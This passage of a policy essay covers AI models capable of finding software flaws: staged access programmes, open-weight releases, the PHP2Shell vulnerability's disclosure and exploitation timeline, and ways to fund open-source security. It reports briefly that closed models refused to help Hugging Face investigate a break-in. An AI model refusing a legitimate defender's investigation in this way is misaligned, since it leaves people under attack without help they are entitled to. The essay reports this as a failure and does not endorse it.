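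Chinese firms are an awkward comparison because they are smaller and disclose under different rules. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain was only about 40 percent and less certain, but that comparison stops in May because some of those firms may have got the model in June. The gain measured against Chinese firms also started small, at about 27 percent in the first month of access and 68 percent in the second, so the early cutoff may explain much of the difference between the two estimates.

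Repairs kept up with the flaws in Mosk's data. Vendors took no longer than before to fix reports from an outside bug-buying programme, and Linux distributors still shipped fixes in a median of one day. But those data leave out flaws that nobody has yet fixed or disclosed. The 13 firms made about 470 extra disclosures a month, or some 2,350 from April to August, while Anthropic's partners had found 10,000 serious flaws by May. A large backlog therefore seems likely, although the two figures don't cover the same firms and companies can repair their own online services without publishing anything.

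The study is good evidence that Glasswing firms could disclose far more flaws without causing more attacks, but it doesn't show that attacks became rarer. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, to about 0.5 percent. But the number of exploited flaws didn't change, and spreading the same number over 2.2 times as many disclosures would by itself cut the share to about 0.6 percent. The study also mostly covers the period before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

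### Z.ai's two weeks and OpenAI's limits on Astra

During its two-week delay, Z.ai let selected security partners use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments and invited maintainers of free software to have a GLM model scan their code, Axios reports. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* adds that Z.ai at first limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users.

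Anthropic says a serious bug found by Mythos Preview also takes two weeks to patch on average. A maintainer who learned of a flaw on the first day could therefore have barely finished a patch before the weights came out, leaving users no time to install it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the standing registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest hacking models.

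OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking capabilities. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI plans to loosen the limits for more defenders through a programme called Daybreak. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for a few days by then, so these limits withhold whatever Astra can do beyond GLM-5.3.

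### Who decides who is trusted

Anthropic chose its own partners. All twelve launch members are based in the United States, and two of them, Amazon and Google, are major investors in Anthropic. Almost any sensible list would have included those two because billions of people use their software, though their investment makes the choice look bad. The choice among smaller applicants is harder to defend because outsiders can't examine it. Anthropic required the organisations it added in June to meet its security standards but didn't publish their names.

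A government could instead decide who gets access. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that the US government lead, partly because it sees classified intelligence about threats. The government is also the only body that can repair software written for its own agencies. But governments have other aims. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June the United States restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens. A foreign hospital that relied on either model would have had no say in that decision.

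Published criteria, a right of appeal and independent vetting would help with both problems, but would add paperwork. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) found related problems in programmes that give academics access to frontier models. Of the ten programmes, nine stated who was eligible, but six didn't say how long access would last, and most didn't make clear whether a winner could start work without further permission from a university. AI models first sorted the programmes' terms, so the exact counts may be off. If a security team wins access in April but its lawyers don't approve it until July, the team loses most of a 143-day head start.

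### Countries and small firms left out

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the capabilities a government has most reason to restrict are the ones its allies' defenders will need. It recommends priority access for allied countries' cybersecurity agencies, incident responders and operators of essential infrastructure. Anthropic's June expansion was a step towards this, adding organisations in more than 15 countries and in fields such as power, water and healthcare, for a total of about 200 partners. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools, so the programme had reached at most one in a thousand of them.

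The reply is that most defenders don't need the model themselves. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a clinic that has never heard of Glasswing gets the repair if it installs updates. This works for widely used products, but not for a program that a contractor wrote for one hospital, or for a router in a Brazilian flat made by a Chinese company that Anthropic excludes. It also doesn't help the firms described in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, which lag behind in basic security.

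Mosk found an unexpected benefit for firms outside Glasswing. After the launch, independent researchers, who earn bounties by reporting flaws, had to compete with the Glasswing firms' own searches. Those who had worked only on these firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. So some of the human effort that Mythos Preview displaced went to firms without it, which helps only if those firms can afford the repairs.

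Price also excludes some defenders. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put the cost of running Mythos at roughly 25 times that of smaller models. A bank can pay that to search its most important code, but a school district that wants an AI agent watching its network all year probably can't afford to. They recommend that the government also negotiate access to cheaper models.

### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

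In the clearest failure, closed models refused to help Hugging Face, a trustworthy defender, investigate the July break-in. They refused because studying an attack means handling attack code, and a filter that sees only the request can't tell an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used an open model, which Axios identifies as GLM-5.2. It trailed the best closed models at hacking but was evidently good enough to be useful.

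Supporters of tiers can reply that this was a failure to recognise a trusted user, which tiers are meant to fix. If Hugging Face had already enrolled in a programme that relaxed the safeguards, it might have got its answers. But someone under attack can't wait for a background check, so developers would have to vet likely victims in advance, and they won't identify all of them. An open-weight model is a useful fallback for the rest, even if it is less capable than the model held back for the top tier, as Hugging Face's was.

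This is a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to ban open weights altogether than for a developer that publishes its older models and restricts only the newest.

### Developers who don't take part

A head start ends as soon as one developer with the same ability publishes its weights, however careful the others are. Suppose three developers reach the same ability one, four and seven months after a rival has given it to defenders. If the second publishes immediately, the head start lasts four months. Z.ai's two-week delay therefore extended the head start by two weeks for everybody. Without GLM-5.3 it would have lasted longer, since Kimi K3, the strongest earlier open-weight model, had not achieved full control in any of 41 exploit tests, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reported that most assessments expected China either to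 have such capabilities already or to develop them in slightly less than a year.

A leak can end the defenders' head start early. If each defender with access had a 0.1 percent chance per month of letting a criminal use its account, the chance of at least one leak within five months would be 22 percent with 50 defenders and 63 percent with 200. The 0.1 percent rate is invented, but the calculation shows that giving more defenders access makes a leak more likely.

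So tiered access can work without everyone's cooperation, but only as a delay, and its length depends on the least cautious of the capable developers. The 2026 delay was useful for software. It gave large companies about enough time to find and repair many of their own flaws, but it was too short for most of the volunteers who maintain free software. A delay of that length would be far too short for biology. In the earlier example of a city that equips 25 classrooms with air filters each working day, 143 days is enough for about 2,500 of its 10,000 classrooms.

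## Why defenses that protect everyone are underfunded

A head start helps only if somebody uses it to build and install defenses, and people often have good reason to leave that work to others. Economists call a good public if one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can easily exclude people who haven't paid. A fix to free software is a public good. Once the compression library's volunteers publish one, any hospital or garden centre can install it, and those that do so without contributing to the work are free riding.

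Suppose a fix costs $20,000 to write and test, and would save each of 100,000 users $5 in expected losses:

Gain to society: 100,000 × $5 − $20,000 = $480,000

Gain to one user who pays for it alone: $5 − $20,000 = −$19,995

The users could split the bill at 20 cents each, but somebody would have to find 100,000 strangers and collect the money. A large enough company could benefit from paying for the whole fix itself. A phone maker, for example, would gain by doing so if it had to bear the losses of more than 4,000 of these users.

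### The lowest dike

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that individual efforts can combine in different ways. He imagined an island where each landowner builds a dike along one stretch of coast. If nine owners build theirs two metres high and the tenth builds only one metre, the sea comes in over the tenth dike, and the island is no safer than if all ten were one metre high. In this weakest-link case, the nine would do better to help pay for the tenth dike than to raise their own.

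In what Hirshleifer called the best-shot case, only the greatest single effort counts, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit destroys it. Each defender is tempted to wait for somebody else to act. An owner on the island has less reason to wait, because no neighbour can make up for a missing dike. The gaps there come mostly from owners who can't afford a dike or don't know that their land is on the coast.

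Writing a software patch is close to the best-shot case, since one good patch serves everybody. But installing it is closer to the weakest-link case, at least within an organisation, because an intruder needs only one unpatched machine.

### PHP2Shell

PHP is a free programming language used by roughly 70 percent of websites. The PHP Foundation, which supports its development, has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. Many people who depend on PHP have never heard of it. Patrick Jordens, who works for a security company, says in IO+'s *PHP vulnerabilities expose the risks of hidden dependencies* (2026) that customers buy an online shop or a portal, not PHP.

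In 2024 Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public funder of free software, commissioned a two-month audit of PHP. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) explains that a tight budget limited the audit to the most critical parts. While fixing the problems the auditors had found, a contractor noticed that PHP could misbehave when it ran out of memory. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*, a Japanese account based on the project's own report, this went unfixed for two years because nobody knew how to attack it and other problems looked more urgent. Each proposed repair also had a drawback, such as breaking old programs or forcing outside developers to change their add-ons, and the developers never reached the consensus they wanted.

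In June 2026 OpenAI launched Patch the Planet, which connects security researchers with the maintainers of free software. *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* (Moon, 2026) describes it as part of the company's Daybreak programme. The security company Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July and used GPT-5.6 Sol in its work for Patch the Planet. On 11 August it reported that the old memory problem could let an attacker take over a web server. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported another route on 24 August. Wiz's researchers, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), say that building the attack was at the edge of what people could do without AI. But a consultant in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* says that a person chose where Calif should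 look, building on a similar bug from 2004.

The Center for AI Safety credits Patch the Planet with leading the team that made the fixes, but OpenAI says in *Patch the Planet* that PHP's maintainers led the repair and the release, while it and others helped with research and coordination. Since July, the maintainers had also published 15 numbered vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

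The project gave the fix to Linux distributors and other suppliers in advance and planned to publish it on 22 October. The table shows what happened instead. It combines Amazon's record of the first attack attempt, from Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026), with the foundation's timeline, summarised in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
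| 17 October | Somebody tries the attack on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers spread online |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP moves the release forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally posts a video of its attack working |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP publishes the fix |

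Keeping a secret among many suppliers is another weakest-link problem, because one careless recipient can reveal it. A self-employed consultant who posted the identification numbers later apologised, saying a contact had told them there was no embargo. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended his decision by pointing out that he had released the fix to everyone, not only to his customers.

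Most PHP users couldn't run Chainguard's software, however, while attackers could study it to work out what it fixed. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws*, Bayer's security chief cites suppliers as saying that attackers now need only six hours and 40 minutes after a patch appears to start exploiting a flaw. Chainguard published six hours and 19 minutes before PHP did, so at that speed an attacker who started immediately would have been ready 21 minutes after the official release. The suppliers' figure is second-hand, and this flaw was harder to exploit than most. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* argues more generally that a company racing to publish first gains publicity while everyone else is exposed for hours. Akamai competes with some of these companies, but the incentive it describes is real.

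### Millions of attempts and 24 firewalls

Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had seen thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws before the announcement. The number rose to tens of thousands within 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and then millions. UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026) reports his claim that the first attempts came ten hours before the announcement.

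Yet on 21 October the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American government networks, had not observed any exploitation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws*. The PHP Foundation's director, Elizabeth Barron, said nobody had reported any before the fix. These statements are compatible with Prince's, because most attempts fail and Amazon's record from 17 October concerns a decoy. But they don't explain how somebody had details of the attack four days early.

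ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reports that CISA added the flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October and gave federal agencies three days to patch them. CISA had not yet published full details of the attacks, according to Teknófilo's *PHP2Shell ya se explota en ataques*. Unit 42 withdrew a claim that attackers had used PHP2Shell to breach a European government, because it couldn't confirm how they got in.

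The best-documented break-ins were to 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, all made by Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company. Hacktron reports that two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. A firewall's control page can run on PHP without the owner knowing, so it is easy to overlook. Three weeks after the fix, ITPro counted only a handful of confirmed break-ins anywhere.

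### Servers left behind

The PHP project's advisory in its *News Archive* (2026) offers finished updates for the four supported versions. For three older ones, it offers only source code changes, for people who can build PHP themselves or have no supplier to do it for them. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* lists no fix from the project for versions 5.4 to 7.3. Volunteers tried to fill the gaps, and Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, singles out Ondřej Surý, a Czech programmer who helped provide updates for old versions. But another volunteer-run source of PHP packages had no update ready on the day of the release.

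Nearly a week later, the internet-scanning company Censys found 32.5 million PHP services reporting a vulnerable version and 11.2 million reporting a fixed one. This probably overstates the danger, because Linux distributors often repair a program without changing its version number. Wiz's data look better, with the number of vulnerable machines falling 67 percent in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one. An organisation that patched nine of its ten servers would contribute to that fall but still count as vulnerable.

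Many owners, including London's Metropolitan Police and parts of the Dutch government, switched off their websites. Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its advice about the flaws.

### Two readings of the same week

PHP2Shell supports the defensive-diffusion scenario in one important way. Defenders had a working attack 71 days before the fix came out, and they used the time to prepare the repair and warn suppliers. A tiny organisation got expert help that it could not have afforded. Anyone who has updated is now safe from flaws that had been in the code for decades. In November, another PHP update fixed 18 numbered vulnerabilities in the newest version, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. If these repairs outnumber the flaws that programmers add, the software is getting safer.

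The other reading is that defenders were lucky. They had seen signs of the problem in 2024 and failed to act. Somebody outside the group had the attack before the fix was out, and most services that reported their version were still vulnerable a week later. Their main protection was that an exploit built for one PHP server rarely works on another. If attackers had broken into one in 1,000 of the 32.5 million services Censys counted, there would have been 32,500 break-ins.

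The optimists are right that one capable team was enough to find the flaws. But the small number of breaches owes more to how awkward these flaws were to exploit than to how fast people installed the fix. That difficulty may not limit breaches from the next flaw of this kind once open models are as good as frontier ones at adapting exploits.

### Money for finding and money for fixing

Most of the new corporate support pays for finding software vulnerabilities. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it promised up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Maintainers can also use the credits to draft fixes, but someone still has to check each fix and decide which old programs it is acceptable to break.

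In May, the PHP Foundation (2026) announced that Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project funded by large technology companies, would pay for one full-time security engineer at the foundation for six months. In *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026), published in June, the foundation already wanted to keep the new security team going far beyond the six months. The grant would have run out around late November, about a month after PHP2Shell.

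Need is growing much faster. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of software vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America alone brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Claude Mythos had found, 67 times the staff of the PHP Foundation. The bank's choice makes sense, because its contractors protect the bank, while a donation to PHP would also protect its competitors.

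If PHP hired ten more engineers at $200,000 a year each, the cost would be $2 million a year, or less than five cents for each of the 43.7 million services in Censys's count. The benefit would very likely be worth more than that to almost every owner, but nobody is in a position to charge them for it.

Donors tend to respond after a disaster. *Le manque de personnel et de financement explique la récente secousse* reports that OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, received less than $2,000 a year in donations before researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in 2014. The Linux Foundation then set up a fund for essential free software. Seven years later, a flaw in Log4j, which a handful of volunteers maintained, exposed millions of servers.

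### Masks, sensors and smallpox

Biological defenses have a similar problem, with higher costs and longer waits. Stockpiles are easy to cut from a budget because they go unused in most years. In March 2020, American health officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion masks, and the national stockpile held about 1 percent of that. Officials had distributed tens of millions during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them.

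If a school's air filters prevent 20 infections among pupils and 30 more among people those pupils would have infected, a school that considers only its own pupils counts 40 percent of the benefit. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that about 36,000 American schools needed to update or replace their heating and ventilation systems. Schools were therefore far behind on ordinary maintenance, even without adding filters to protect against a deliberate epidemic.

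Detection is most like Hirshleifer's island, since a disease can spread unnoticed from whichever country monitors least. In 2022 the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that poorer countries needed about $10 billion more a year in outside funding to prepare for pandemics. The Pandemic Fund, set up that year, raised about $2 billion in its first phase, to spend over several years.

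Governments have funded a weakest-link good before, when they eradicated smallpox between 1967 and 1980 for about $300 million, roughly a third of it from international donors. Rich countries had a clear reason to pay, because they could stop vaccinating their own people once every country was free of the disease. Monitoring for new diseases has no such end point, so keeping donors interested is harder.

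### Grants and their limits

Direct grants are the quickest remedy. The PHP Foundation says that without its funding, several people could not have worked on the flaw full time. But six months is a short time to learn a large program, and the 2024 audit shows the risk of paying people to find flaws without also paying to fix them.

More money would not have solved every problem. Root.cz's *PHP chce vylepšit bezpečnostní politiku a nasadí více odborníků, auditorů i nástrojů* reports that PHP's security team plans to let a majority decide on fixes instead of waiting for unanimity, and to involve the foundation's leaders earlier in hard cases. Those changes cost almost nothing, but the foundation is also asking hosting firms, cloud companies and public bodies for long-term support.

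Sundararajan worries that AI companies that fund defenses could end up selling tools to attackers and protection to their victims, much as Roman fire crews could demand any price while a building burned. Patch the Planet did help PHP, but OpenAI can end it at any time.

### Making sellers pay

Holding volunteers liable for a program they give away would mostly persuade them to stop. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act instead puts duties on companies that sell products containing software, and largely spares volunteers. In the $20,000 example, a firewall maker with 10,000 customers has no financial reason to pay for the fix if the customers bear the losses. If it has to cover their losses, the fix is worth $50,000 to it. Liability gives more companies a reason to pay for a fix alone, though they may still wait for one another. Andrey Lukashenkov, of the security company Vulners, thinks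 the EU's approach is sensible but warns that a company can comply with the rules without closing flaws any faster.

Patching deadlines are a blunter tool. India now expects organisations to patch internet-facing flaws within 12 hours if attackers are already exploiting them. Lukashenkov objects that global companies have to work across time zones and approval chains, and that haste encourages bad fixes. Hendrix and Faler take the November outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration as a sign that rushed patches are causing failures. A deadline also can't help someone running a PHP version for which nobody has written a fix.

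Governments could also use their contracts to require every supplier to list the free software in its products, use only supported versions and pass a small share of the price to maintainers. If a government spent $400 million a year on websites, 0.5 percent would pay for PHP's ten engineers. Suppliers could not undercut one another by refusing, since the rule would bind every bidder. The requirement to use supported versions may matter most, because nearly 73 percent of PHP installations run abandoned versions, according to Tom's Hardware. But these rules would not cover websites that governments don't buy, such as a small shop's old site.

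### Buterin's matching formula

Somebody must then decide which projects deserve the money. In 2018 Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed quadratic funding, in which small donors guide a large matching fund. A project that receives donations c₁, c₂ and so on gets

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

If one company gives $100, the project gets $100. If 100 people give $1 each, it gets 100², or $10,000, with the fund adding $9,900. The hundredth donor's $1 raises the total from $9,801 to $10,000, an increase of $199. This gives people a strong reason not to free ride, because a donation that would have achieved almost nothing alone now achieves a lot.

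Someone still has to pay for the matching fund, and it is usually too small to cover the full formula, so organisers scale every match down. One person could also turn $100 into $10,000 by splitting it across 100 fake accounts, so organisers need a reliable way to check identities. For PHP, the bigger difficulty is that people don't donate to software they don't know they use.

Buterin has since backed "deep funding", which follows the dependencies between programs so that money given to a web shop's software, for example, would also reach PHP. People judge some of the comparisons, such as how much the shop depends on PHP and how much on its database. AI models estimate the rest, and the people's judgments determine which model's estimates to trust. This deals with the invisibility problem better than a vote does, but organisers have tried it only on a small scale, mostly with software for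 Ethereum. It would add little for school filters or masks, because officials already know what to buy and need a budget that lasts between epidemics.
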